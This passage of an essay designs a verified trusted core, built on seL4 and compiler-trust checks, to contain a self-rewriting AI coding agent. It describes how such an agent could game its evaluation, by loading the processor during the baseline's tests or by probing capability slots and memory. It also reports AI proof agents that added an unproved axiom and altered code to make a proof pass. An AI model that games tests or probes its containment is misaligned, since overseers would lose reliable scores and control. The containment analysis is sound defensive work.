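Write-protecting the clock is not enough to keep timed tests fair. Suppose the core retests the current version whenever it tests a new one, for a fair comparison, while some of the agent's other processes are still running. If those processes keep the processor busy during the current version's test and then stop, the current version runs out of time on some tests and the new one looks better. The agent can do this without altering the clock or making a forbidden access. To prevent it, the core has to stop the agent's other processes or reserve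 a fixed share of the machine for each test.

The protected set, like the TCB, depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee is that the agent can contact only approved addresses, the private tests don't matter. But if the gateway's list contains names, such as a package server's, the protected set must include the service that converts names into network addresses, because anyone who controls that service can direct an approved name to a different machine.

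### The tools that build the core

The build tools raise a further difficulty because other tools built them. A C compiler is usually written in C and compiled by an earlier version of itself, so the program that people run may be compromised even if its source is clean.

Karger and Schell (1974) described the danger in *Multics Security Evaluation*, after examining the time-sharing system Multics for the US Air Force. An attacker could hide a trap door in the operating system's machine code, where nobody reading the source would see it, but the next recompilation would remove it. Karger and Schell pointed out that a trap door in the compiler could put it back. Most of the Multics supervisor was written in PL/I, so the compiler could recognize a supervisor module and add the hidden code each time it compiled one. The PL/I compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could reinsert its own trap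 door when it compiled itself. According to Multicians, a site about the history of Multics, this idea took up only a few lines of the report.

Ten years later Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to do it in Unix, which he had helped create. He began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, and the compiler has to translate this into the character's code, 11. A programmer first puts the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with `\v` itself. The number is then no longer in the source, but each compiler still puts it into the next one it compiles.

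A trap door can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way to log in.
2. He adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes.
3. He compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He removes both changes from the source.

Anyone who recompiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler, which will also compromise the login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code. He added that he could equally have used an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that such flaws are harder to detect at lower levels.

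The coding agent could get into this position through honest work. Suppose it writes a faster compiler, and the operator uses that compiler to build the next release of the core. The operator may read every line of the core's source and still install a program that the agent has altered. Reading the compiler's source would not rule this out if the agent also supplied the executable.

David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation on diverse double-compiling offers a test. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its supposed source, and $T$ a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. Write $X(s)$ for the program that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The tester computes

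$$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s),$$

and compares $B_2$ with $A$ bit by bit. $B_1$ will usually differ from $A$ because $T$ generates different machine code, but if $s$ is the true source, the two should behave identically as compilers. They should therefore produce the same output from $s$. That output is $B_2$ in one case and $A$ in the other, provided that $A$ originally compiled itself and that compilation always gives the same result from the same input. A hidden trap door in $A$ would make the comparison fail unless $T$ inserted the same one.

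The test shows that the compiler matches its source, but somebody still has to read that source. The test also needs a $T$ that the agent has had no chance to influence, so the operator should keep a compiler from before the agent started work.

Another approach is to prove properties of the compiler's output. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour, which shifts most of the trust to the proof checker and a few unproved steps, such as assembling and linking. The seL4 kernel's proof extends to its binary, so nobody has to trust the C compiler for the verified version. A proof about the exact bytes that the processor will run holds regardless of who or what produced them.

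### A fixed core and the Gödel machine

All of this assumes that some part of the system should stay fixed. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, makes no such assumption. It is a program that can rewrite any of its own software, including the part that decides which rewrites to make. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own code and a utility function, which assigns a value to possible futures. While it works, it searches for a proof that

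$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{switch to the new program now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep searching}],$$

where $u$ is the utility and $\mathbb{E}$ its expected value. If it finds a proof, it makes the change. The alternative to switching includes any better rewrite that the search might have found later, so by the machine's own axioms no change is premature.

The Gödel machine also always has a checker between a proposed rewrite and its execution, but a successful rewrite can replace that checker. No improvement is off limits in principle, though any replacement must pass the current checker before taking over. The coding agent cannot get a better scorer or a faster core this way, however strong its argument for the change.

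The proof requirement makes the Gödel machine impractical for a system like the coding agent. Nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt will make a language model write better programs, so a machine that required such proofs would probably never change its prompt. The trusted core accepts a change because of a test score, which is far weaker evidence but takes minutes to get. Weak evidence is enough because the limits on the agent's accesses do not depend on whether the new version is better. If the core accepts a worse version because of a misleading score, that version still cannot read the private tests or use an unapproved address.

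The closure rule also applies to the Gödel machine. Its proofs rely on axioms about the hardware and the world, and a proof from those axioms cannot establish that they are true. If an axiom is false, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

A fixed core has a large practical advantage for assurance because people can spend years verifying it, and the result still applies after the agent has rewritten itself ten thousand times. The operator can check the running core against the verified one by comparing their hashes.

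This protection also prevents the system from repairing or improving anything in the protected set. A bug in the scorer remains even if the agent finds it and works out a fix. If the private tests become too easy, the core cannot identify a better version. The agent may also get better at exploiting quirks of a fixed test than at programming.

An operator can relieve some of this by updating the core from outside. The agent could write the proposed update, as long as it arrives as ordinary text in the workspace and the operator has it verified, built with the core's own tools and signed before installing it. This makes the operator's review part of the mechanism, and a capable agent's proposals may be difficult to review. Frequent updates also reduce the advantage of having a fixed core.

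The closure rule makes the choice more restrictive because developers must freeze things they would have liked the agent to improve. Comparing two scores takes a few lines of code, but the protected set for that comparison already includes a compiler, an interpreter and their libraries, which can run to millions of lines.

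## Size, proof effort and the trusted computing base

A protected set of millions of lines is far too large to meet the verifiability requirement. The operating systems of 1972 were much smaller, at 100,000 instructions or more, but nearly all of those instructions were privileged, so an evaluator would have had to show that every part was correct. Anderson thought that size and complexity made this virtually impossible for the code as written, and he saw no practical way to do it for the running system, with all the paths it might take through that code.

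Anderson proposed running most operating system services with only the calling user's access. Security would then depend only on the table of authorizations, the programs that maintain it and the functions that create descriptors. He expected these to be a small part of the system.

Several groups tried to build such a kernel. By the mid-1970s MITRE, a research corporation that worked for the Air Force, had a prototype of fewer than 1,000 lines of source code running on a PDP-11/45 minicomputer. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) group it with other projects of that decade whose builders verified only a design or part of an implementation, by hand or with early tools. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation came much closer to a product with a security kernel for its VAX computers. That kernel had grown to nearly 50,000 statements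 when the company cancelled it in 1990, after customers had tried it but before it went on sale. Even the Orange Book's top rating, which Digital was aiming for, required proofs about the design but not the code.

seL4's developers finished their proof about the code in 2009, 37 years after Anderson's report. They had to design the kernel around that goal, and much of the design consisted of leaving things out.

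### What a small kernel leaves out

A microkernel moves the file systems, network software and drivers of a monolithic kernel such as Linux into ordinary processes called servers, which programs use by sending messages. The seL4 microkernel's designers followed the minimality principle, that the kernel should include nothing a program outside it could do instead (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). seL4 contains only a way to call another process, a way to synchronize processes, thin wrappers around page tables, threads, limits on processor time, and some basic handling of interrupts and hardware errors. This takes 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code.

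The kernel also leaves policy to programs outside it. For example, one of these programs can choose a fixed share of the processor for a thread, and the kernel enforces that limit. In the running example, the trusted core would set the agent's compute budget and the kernel would enforce it, although seL4's proof does not yet cover the version with this feature.

seL4 even makes user processes supply the memory for the kernel's records. Most kernels keep a pool of memory for these records and need code to decide who gets how much of it. seL4 instead reserves a fixed amount for itself at startup and gives the first user process capabilities to all the rest. To create a thread, a process must convert some of its own free memory into a thread object, which holds the kernel's record of that thread. The kernel therefore needs no allocation policy and cannot run out of memory, and an agent that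 starts thousands of threads uses up only its own supply.

Drivers can be smaller when they run outside the kernel. Heiser compares two drivers for the same Ethernet controller. The Linux driver has 4,775 lines, while the one a second-year student wrote for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569. Some of the difference is code that LionsOS moves to a separate component, which shares the device among several programs. But most of these components have fewer than 500 lines each, and the kernel isolates them from each other.

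The traditional objection to microkernels was that they were slow. A request to a server makes the processor enter and leave the kernel twice, instead of once as in a monolithic kernel, and switch between processes twice. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) put the round trip at 500 to 800 processor cycles in kernels of seL4's family, which is well under a microsecond.

### A count of Linux vulnerabilities

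To estimate how much this design would improve security, Biggs and his two co-authors took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated critical in late 2017. They asked what effect each would have had in a hypothetical operating system with the same functions built on seL4. They judged the damage to an imaginary bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the display. Two of them classified each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three entries had too little information to classify.

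| Effect of the changed design | Vulnerabilities | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| A microkernel removes the threat | 33 | 29% |
| A verified microkernel removes it | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No change | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was an arithmetic error in a driver for wireless peripherals. In Linux, an attacker could use it to run code with the kernel's full privileges, whereas a compromised driver running in its own process could do little more than talk to the wireless server. The 12 that needed verification were in code for jobs that a microkernel also has to do, such as managing page tables. One of the five unaffected cases involved a touchscreen driver that could rewrite the machine's firmware over an internal connection, and so take control before any kernel started.

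Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96 percent of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. This is true on the catalogue's scale, but generous, because the scale reserves "critical" for something close to total compromise. In the largest group, the attacker can still read or alter data that the application uses. For the coding agent's private tests, a flaw in the file server that discloses every file would be as bad as a flaw in the kernel. The 40 percent figure, which counts only threats that disappear completely, is the better guide to whether a specific guarantee would hold. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. They also worked at the institutions that developed seL4, and they compared the bugs of a real system with the expected behaviour of a hypothetical one, whose servers would have had their own bugs.

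### The cost of a proof

A small kernel can still contain many bugs. Biggs and colleagues cite half a bug per thousand lines as the most optimistic estimate for ordinary software, which would give Linux about 13,000 bugs and a kernel of seL4's size four or five. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, reports 160 bugs in seL4. The comparison is partly unfair, because the estimate is for finished software and the count covers a new kernel's whole development. But testing and early use found only 16 of the 160, and the developers found the other 144 while trying to prove the C code correct.

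The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the assembly and the start-up code. It took 200,000 lines of handwritten proof script for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Design, documentation, code and proof together took about 25 person-years. Heiser attributes 11 of those to the proof itself, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems quotes a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for conventional certification at a high level. At that rate, certifying the kernel without any proof would have cost $8.7 million.

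Larger systems cost disproportionately more. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, compared the length of formal statements with the length of their proofs for 15,018 lemmas, which had about 215,000 lines of proof between them. They found a consistent quadratic relationship. If $n$ is the size of the statement and $P$ the size of its proof, then roughly

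$$P = c\,n^2$$

for some constant $c$.

Treating the whole of seL4 as one statement shows what this implies. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the simplest version of seL4's specification, the description of what the kernel should do, at about 3,000 lines. With 200,000 lines of proof, $c$ is about 0.022. A specification of 6,000 lines would then need 800,000 lines of proof, and one of 30,000 lines would need 20 million. These numbers are only an illustration, because they extend a finding about single lemmas to an entire project, but they explain why a kernel designer would strongly resist adding a feature.

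Splitting a system into modules ought to help. If $k$ modules each have a specification of size $n/k$, the total is

$$k \cdot c\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{c\,n^2}{k}.$$

Splitting the system into ten modules would cut the 200,000 lines to 20,000. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because each module also needs a description of how it interacts with the others. If those descriptions made every specification 50% longer, the total would rise by a factor of $1.5^2$, to 45,000 lines.

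Dividing the proof into modules would still save effort, but a microkernel is hard to divide because its functions are so entangled. When a process revokes a capability in seL4, the kernel may have to destroy a thread or a page table and reclaim its memory, so a correct statement about revocation has to mention threads, page tables and memory. Modular proofs work better outside the kernel, where hardware keeps the components apart and a proof about one server can ignore the internals of the others. The minimality principle therefore reduces proof effort both by shrinking the entangled part and by moving everything else outside the kernel, where it can be verified in separate pieces.

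### Proofs written by AI agents

All of this reasoning assumes that people write the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two professors at MIT, instead had AI agents write proofs about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that they use for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. It keeps its file system and drivers inside the kernel, runs on several processors at once, and allows interrupts while kernel code is running, all of which make proofs harder. The professors worked out the method and the main abstractions, then directed many copies of Claude Code, which wrote the proofs in Rocq, another proof assistant.

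| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| What the proof is about | C code on one processor core | Binary code on eight cores, with devices and power failures |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1,597,440 lines |
| Proof lines per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Author of the proof | People | AI agents |
| Time | 11 person-years | 102 days, two people directing |

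Even if both professors worked on every one of those days, that comes to about seven person-months. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the rental of some cloud machines. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in its text-search program. In one of the kernel bugs, a processor could keep running cached instructions from an earlier process after the kernel had loaded a new program into the same memory.

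The ratio of proof to code is a poor measure, although xv6's looks ten times worse than seL4's. microkerneldude's blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) points out that a ratio between two quantities means little unless one grows in proportion to the other, and proof size does not grow in proportion to code size. The ratio also depends on how much people choose to prove. seL4's proofs have grown to well over a million lines since 2009 while the kernel has stayed small, so its ratio is now around 100. For xv6, tools generated about 331,000 of the lines, and roughly 264,000 more concern programs that run on top of the kernel. The agents also had instructions to write long, explicit proofs because Rocq checks those faster. An agent later translated everything into Lean, another proof assistant, at about half the length.

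Of these figures, only human labour has changed much, and it has not fallen to zero. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, which contain about three times as much text as their paper. The agents were good at proving a well-stated fact about a single function and bad at inventing abstractions. When verifying the file system, for instance, they reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks until the professors made them define files and directories. On several large tasks, an agent added lemmas for days without making progress, and the professors had to discard the work and restate the goal.

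He and colleagues tested something narrower, a program that searches for a proof one step at a time. A small language model suggests steps, and conventional tools repair them or discard dead ends. On a benchmark taken from seL4's proofs, the program proved 77.6 percent of the theorems, against 40.3 percent for Sledgehammer, the standard automatic tool in Isabelle. Most of those theorems are short. The proofs it could replace made up 36.2 percent of the lines in the benchmark, and it proved only about a fifth of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. It also started from theorems that people had stated. The xv6 result, which came from much larger models guided by people, is better evidence of what AI can now do for a whole kernel.

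Proofs that take little effort also make a verified core easier to change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. Any change to the source shifts addresses throughout the binary and breaks proofs that mention them, and repairing those by hand would be tedious. The agents typically needed 35 minutes per update, although one took more than 12 hours. An operator therefore no longer has to choose between leaving a bug in the trusted core and running the fixed core unproved for a year.

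### Why nobody has to trust the prover

A security guarantee can depend on a proof written by a language model, because a proof assistant can check the proof. It reduces the proof to steps that its checker can compare with a short list of logical rules, so the check fails if the model invents a lemma or skips a case. Nobody has to judge the author's competence or honesty, or read 1.6 million lines of proof. The coding agent could even write the proof for a new release of its own trusted core, provided that the operator runs the check on a copy of the checker that the agent cannot alter.

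The checker cannot verify that a theorem is the one people wanted. The seL4 kernel's developers warn on its website that proofs show exactly what their authors stated, which may differ from what they meant. One xv6 agent could not prove that a function was correct because the function had a bug. It didn't notice the bug, so it changed the code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. In another xv6 proof, Rocq accepted a theorem that the file system survives power failures, but the theorem assumed that the machine got a fresh disk at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design note that the professors had not read to the end.

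Neither problem required a hostile agent, and both are easy to find for someone who knows where to look. Rocq has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich run it on their final theorem. The assumption about the disk was visible in the theorem's statement. After agents rewrote specifications to make the proofs easier, the professors also learned to keep each function's specification in a separate file from its proof.

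So people still have some reading to do. For the main xv6 theorem, Kaashoek and Zeldovich counted every definition that its meaning depends on:

| What the theorem's meaning depends on | Lines |
|---|---|
| Model of the RISC-V processor | 21,212 |
| Model of the machine and its shared memory | 1,202 |
| Models of the devices | 1,797 |
| Initial disk contents | 37 |
| The conclusion about what the system may print | 1,591 |

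The proof also requires trust in Rocq's checker, the program that translates the processor model into Rocq's language, and a Python script that copies the kernel's binary into the proof. It does not require trust in the C compiler, because the proof is about the binary.

The total is almost 26,000 lines, nearly four times as long as the kernel. A person could read all of xv6 in less time, but that would not have been enough, because its ten kernel bugs had survived in code that its authors teach from. The processor model describes a published standard, so other projects can use and test the same text, and an error in it affects everyone who relies on that processor. Without the model, about 4,600 lines are specific to this proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* makes a similar case for its own list of such dependencies, arguing that people can examine a few specific assumptions instead of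 many thousands of lines of code.

### Whether the core has to be small

Anderson equated being small enough with being provable, so size mattered to him only as a proxy for verifiability. At the time, people verified code by reading and testing it, and both become infeasible as code grows.

seL4's 144 late bugs show that a small program can still be wrong. Agents have verified xv6, even though it breaks nearly every rule for keeping proofs manageable, but xv6 is still a short program, and nobody has done this for anything near the size of Linux. If proof effort really grows with the square of the specification's size, an agent that makes proof a hundred times cheaper lets the specification grow only tenfold for the same money.

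A small core would still be better even if proofs took no effort. People have to read the statement of what the core does, and a core with many features needs a long one. The conclusion of the xv6 theorem takes 1,591 lines to describe what a handful of simple commands may print. A comparable description of a Python interpreter would be far longer, and errors in it would be hard to find, as they are in code. A larger core also gives the agent more ways to cause behaviour that the theorem does not cover, such as differences in timing.

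The third requirement is therefore better stated today as a limit on how much people must read and believe than as a limit on lines of code. A 50,000-line core with a two-page specification and a checked proof might satisfy it, while a 500-line core would not if nobody could state its purpose precisely. Counting lines is still reasonable for anyone without a proof, which includes nearly everyone who builds agents today.

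### The trusted computing base of one guarantee

Suppose the coding agent runs on seL4 and the operator wants to keep the private tests secret from it. The core has to give each new version the test inputs to score it, so the operator cannot guarantee that the agent never reads any part of the tests. A workable guarantee is that none of the agent's processes ever obtains the expected answers and that, once its test run ends, no process can pass on the inputs it was given. This guarantee depends on all of the following.

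| Component | How a fault could break the guarantee | Assurance available |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, memory and IOMMU | Fail to enforce the page tables or the limits on devices | Manufacturer's testing |
| Firmware and boot loader | Start an altered kernel | Signatures, no proof |
| seL4 | Let a process use an object without a capability | Proof, for 10,000 to 12,000 lines |
| First user process and its configuration | Give the agent a capability to the tests by mistake | Review of a short file |
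| Disk driver and file server | Return the tests to the wrong process | Review, or a proof for each component |
| Scorer, with its interpreter and libraries | Put answers in a reply, or fail to erase a finished test process | Review of the scorer only |
| Tools that built these programs | Insert code that copies the tests | Trusted copies of the tools |
| Backups and the operator's account | Expose another copy of the tests | Ordinary office security |

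The kernel is only one of the eight rows, and not a large one. If the scorer is a Python program, the trusted computing base also includes the Python interpreter, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of C. seL4's confidentiality proof does not help if the scorer, which is allowed to read the tests, sends them to the agent in an error message. The xv6 proof would contribute less because it does not cover leaks between processes.

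The table omits the language model and everything in the workspace because they cannot break this guarantee. It also omits the gateway, provided that the process under test has no capability to use it. A graphics driver can be left out if an IOMMU confines its device.

The operator can take more components off the trusted list. If the scorer encrypts the tests before storing them and keeps the key in its own memory, a faulty disk driver or file server can lose the tests but cannot reveal them. Biggs and colleagues assumed the same precaution in their hypothetical application. Rewriting the scorer as a few hundred lines of C would remove the Python interpreter from the list, and a program of that size is a realistic target for an AI-written proof. The score itself would still reveal a little about the tests each time the core sends it to the agent, as it does by design.

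## What the seL4 proofs guarantee about any program

The kernel's row in that table depends on several theorems that seL4's developers first proved between 2009 and 2013. Some show that the running kernel does what its specification describes. Others show that a kernel with that behaviour keeps each program within its authority. The coding agent's operator needs both kinds, because a kernel could implement a careless specification perfectly and still let the agent reach the private tests.

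### Four descriptions of one kernel

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail and proves that each lower level agrees with the one above it. Later work extended the proof to the compiled binary that the processor runs. The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how the levels differ.

| Description | What the scheduler does | What the link to the level above rules out |
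|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Picks any thread that is ready, or idles | (top level) |
| Executable specification | Searches queues in order of priority | Flawed algorithms, missing checks on a program's input |
| C code | Follows pointers through linked lists | Coding slips, invalid memory accesses, endless loops |
| Binary | Runs the compiled instructions | Compiler and linker errors |

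The links are refinement proofs. Treat each description as a state machine, and let $\mathrm{exec}(M,s,a)$ be the set of observable states that machine $M$ can reach from state $s$ through the sequence of transitions $a$. Then a concrete machine $C$ refines an abstract machine $A$ when

$$\forall s, a:\quad \mathrm{exec}(C,s,a) \subseteq \mathrm{exec}(A,s,a).$$

The C scheduler picks one of the several threads the abstract scheduler could have picked, so the inclusion holds. It would fail if the C code could ever pick a thread that was not ready. Refinement is transitive, so the proofs between adjacent levels together show that the bottom level refines the top.

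Nobody can examine every sequence of transitions, so the proofs work one transition at a time. A relation $R$ pairs each concrete state $s$ with the abstract states $\sigma$ that it represents. For example, the record of which capabilities derive from which is a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list in C. The developers had to show that

$$R(\sigma,s) \wedge s \to_C s' \implies \exists \sigma':\ \sigma \to_A \sigma' \wedge R(\sigma',s').$$

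If matching states always lead to matching states, induction covers sequences of any length.

Most of the proof work went into establishing more than 150 invariants, facts that are true of every state the kernel can reach. Some of them ensure that when the kernel reuses a block of memory, no reference to the old contents remains anywhere in the machine. They guarantee that every object in use has a capability somewhere, and that any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. If the block's capability has no descendants, then nothing in the block is in use, so the kernel needs only one quick check before reusing it. Without this guarantee, the agent might keep a reference to memory that later held part of the trusted core.

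Proving the first link exposed design errors, such as operations whose side effects broke an invariant elsewhere. Proving the link to C exposed mostly slips, including the 144 late bugs. For instance, the interrupt controller on ARM processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of C tested for a null value. If the proof's assumptions hold, the two links together guarantee that no sequence of kernel calls, however malformed the arguments, can make the kernel crash, loop forever or follow a bad pointer.

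### From C to the binary

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. When the developers later tried CompCert, a verified compiler, the kernel crashed because its linker scripts relied on the behavior of GCC, the usual compiler. They could easily fix that, but a more lasting problem was that CompCert's theorem covers only programs that obey the C standard. Kernel programmers break the standard on purpose, for instance when they treat a number as a memory address.

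Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the alternative they chose, translation validation, which checks one particular output of a compiler instead of the compiler itself:

1. A tool reads the bytes of the binary and uses a formal model of the ARM instruction set to derive a logical description of each function.
2. Another tool converts this description, and the formal meaning of the corresponding C function, into a common language of graphs.
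3. Two automatic solvers search for a proof that the compiled function does only what the C function allows.

With GCC at a moderate optimization setting, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except the short routines that operate the hardware, which that proof already assumed were correct. It failed for the fastpath, a hand-tuned shortcut for sending messages, because the fastpath contains some of the same hardware instructions. At the higher setting that developers normally use, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. The result therefore relies on a checking tool and two solvers instead of a whole compiler. That is a big improvement, but the result is still weaker than the higher-level proofs, which Isabelle's small proof checker verified.

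### The integrity theorem

With functional correctness alone, an operator would have to consider every kernel call in every state of the abstract specification to work out whether the agent can alter the scorer. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves a theorem that lets the operator answer the question by reading a graph.

Every object in the system gets a label, such as "agent" for all the agent's threads, page tables and memory. The authority graph $p$ has arrows between labels, each marked with a kind of authority: Read, Write, Send, Receive, Grant (passing on capabilities with a message), Reset, or Everything. A large system may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities but only a few labels.

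$\mathrm{fits}(p,s)$ means that $p$ is well formed (defined below) and has an arrow for every authority that exists in state $s$, including authority left over from earlier checks. For example, the kernel does not recheck the capability of a thread that is waiting to finish sending a message, so the waiting thread itself counts as having authority to send. Existing page table entries count too.

Now let $u$ be the label of the running thread, and let $s \to s'$ be one step of the system. The integrity theorem and its companion, authority confinement, are

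$$\mathrm{fits}(p,s) \implies \mathrm{integrity}_u(p,s,s'), \qquad \mathrm{fits}(p,s) \implies \mathrm{fits}(p,s').$$

Here $\mathrm{integrity}_u(p,s,s')$ means that the arrows from $u$ permit every difference between $s$ and $s'$. The subject $u$ may change its own objects in any way. With a Write arrow, it may change the memory at the other end. With a Send arrow, it may deliver a message to a thread waiting for one, which changes the receiver's message registers and sets the receiver running. A Read arrow permits no changes. Authority confinement means that a graph that covered all the authority before the step still covers all the authority after it.

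The graph is well formed for $u$ if it meets these conditions:

- $u$ has full authority over its own label and does not have Everything authority over any other.
- No Grant connection links $u$ to another label.
- $u$ has Send authority wherever an interrupt can deliver a message, because an interrupt may arrive while $u$ is running and the theorem attributes the message to $u$.

Only the running subject has to meet these conditions, so a system can include a trusted program with far more authority. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks. A small manager can reach both networks. To switch networks, it destroys the router, an untrusted copy of Linux, and starts a new one that can access only one network. The theorem covers everything the router does, but somebody has to verify the manager's code. The coding agent corresponds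 to the router, and the trusted core to the manager.

Sewell and colleagues proved all this about the abstract specification. It also holds for the C code by refinement, because the C code has no behaviour that the specification lacks.

### A correct starting state

Both theorems assume a starting state that is consistent with the graph. The first user process, which holds the capabilities to all free memory, must create that state by setting up the other programs and handing out their capabilities.

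The developers wrote a language, capDL, for listing every object and capability that a system should start with, and an initialiser that builds the system from such a list. Klein and colleagues report a theorem that, given a well-formed list, the initialiser either halts the machine or produces exactly the listed objects and capabilities, apart from their physical addresses. A machine that runs out of memory halfway through therefore stops instead of starting with only some of its restrictions in place. In 2014 the theorem applied to a model of the initialiser's design, and the C code had not yet been proved.

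For the coding agent, this would let the operator review the list instead of the set-up code. The operator would still have to check that no process with the agent's label has a capability to the private tests. The first process must also give up its own authority once it has finished. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) analyses a configuration in which this process destroys itself.

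### What the confidentiality theorem adds

Integrity does not prevent a program from reading an object, because reading the object does not change it. Murray and colleagues define a leak by comparing two runs that differ only in a secret. If the agent ends in different states in the two runs, the secret has leaked to it.

They divide the system into partitions, one for each label, and derive from the authority graph which partitions may send information to which. Write $c \rightsquigarrow q$ if information may flow from $c$ to $q$, and $s \sim_q t$ if everything that $q$ may observe is the same in states $s$ and $t$. Let $c$ be the partition that is running, and let $s'$ and $t'$ be the states after one step. The theorem is then equivalent to

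$$s \sim_q t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{\text{scheduler}} t \;\wedge\; (c \rightsquigarrow q \Rightarrow s \sim_c t) \implies s' \sim_q t'.$$

Let $q$ be the agent, and let $s$ and $t$ be identical except for the answers in the private tests. While the agent or any program without access to the tests is running, the conditions on the left hold, so the agent learns nothing about the answers. The conditions fail when the scorer runs, because it reads the tests and may send the agent a score. The answers can therefore reach the agent through the registers and memory in the kernel's model only if the scorer leaks them, so the scorer is the only program that needs to be reviewed for such leaks.

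Refinement does not preserve every confidentiality property. If a specification lets the kernel set a program-visible value to either 0 or 1, an implementation that sets it according to a secret still refines the specification. The developers therefore had to remove all such choices from the specification, and doing so revealed several possible leaks.

Deleting a capability can leak information between partitions, which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted, so the effects of a deletion can depend on whether another partition also holds one. The theorem therefore requires the system to start with a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no program can delete it. It also requires every interrupt except the timer to be off, so drivers must poll their devices. Partitions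 must take turns on a fixed schedule, and the developers had to change the kernel to support this. The theorem does not cover timing channels.

### Why rewriting makes no difference

These theorems assume nothing about the code that user programs run. In the 2009 model, a step by a user program can make any change to the memory that the program can access. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues write that the proof covers user behaviours "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". Later versions of the model limit these changes to memory that the page tables make available to the running thread, but still do not specify which instructions cause them.

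Program code is data in memory. When the coding agent rewrites its planner, it changes bytes that carry the agent's own label, and the integrity theorem always allows such changes. When the agent later runs the new code, each step is one of the arbitrary steps that the model already includes.

The full argument is by induction. Let $s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n$ be a run in which the agent, with label $u$, takes every step.

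1. The initialiser has produced a state that fits the graph, so $\mathrm{fits}(p,s_0)$ holds.
2. If $\mathrm{fits}(p,s_i)$ holds, then by the two theorems the next step satisfies $\mathrm{integrity}_u(p,s_i,s_{i+1})$, and $\mathrm{fits}(p,s_{i+1})$ holds, so the same reasoning applies to the step after that.
3. Integrity is transitive, as Sewell and colleagues proved: two permitted changes in a row amount to a permitted change. Therefore $\mathrm{integrity}_u(p,s_0,s_n)$ holds for every $n$.

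The proof would be the same if a program's code changed at every step, and it doesn't need a definition of self-modification. An ordinary interpreter shows why. Its machine code never changes, but it can behave in any way, depending on the script it reads.

In practice other programs run in between. If the graph is well formed for each of them, their steps satisfy the theorem under their own labels. The trusted core has too much authority for the graph to be well formed for it, so somebody must show that each of its actions leaves the system in a state that fits $p$ or a new graph the operator has approved.

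Zhang and Zhang had to assume a monitor without defects for their result about evolving agents. The seL4 kernel is such a monitor for the objects it controls, and its proof replaces that assumption.

### Three rewrites of the coding agent

Suppose the operator starts the agent with this graph. The workspace is memory with the agent's label. The agent has a Send arrow to a request channel and a Receive arrow from a reply channel, and the gateway is at the other end of both. The agent also has a Read arrow to the page that shows its compute budget. No arrow leads from the agent to the private tests, the log or the core.

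In its first rewrite, the agent edits its planner's prompts and Python source, changing only files in the workspace. The Python interpreter's machine code stays the same, so checking only for altered executables would find nothing, although the agent may now behave quite differently.

For the second, the agent compiles a tool that bypasses its Python harness and calls the kernel directly. The tool tries every slot number in the agent's capability table. Calls on empty slots fail, and the other slots refer to objects that the agent could already use. The tool then tries to write to every memory address, and the processor stops it wherever the page table has no writable entry. The tool bypasses any rules in the harness that kept the agent's earlier conduct good, but the kernel's limits don't depend on those rules.

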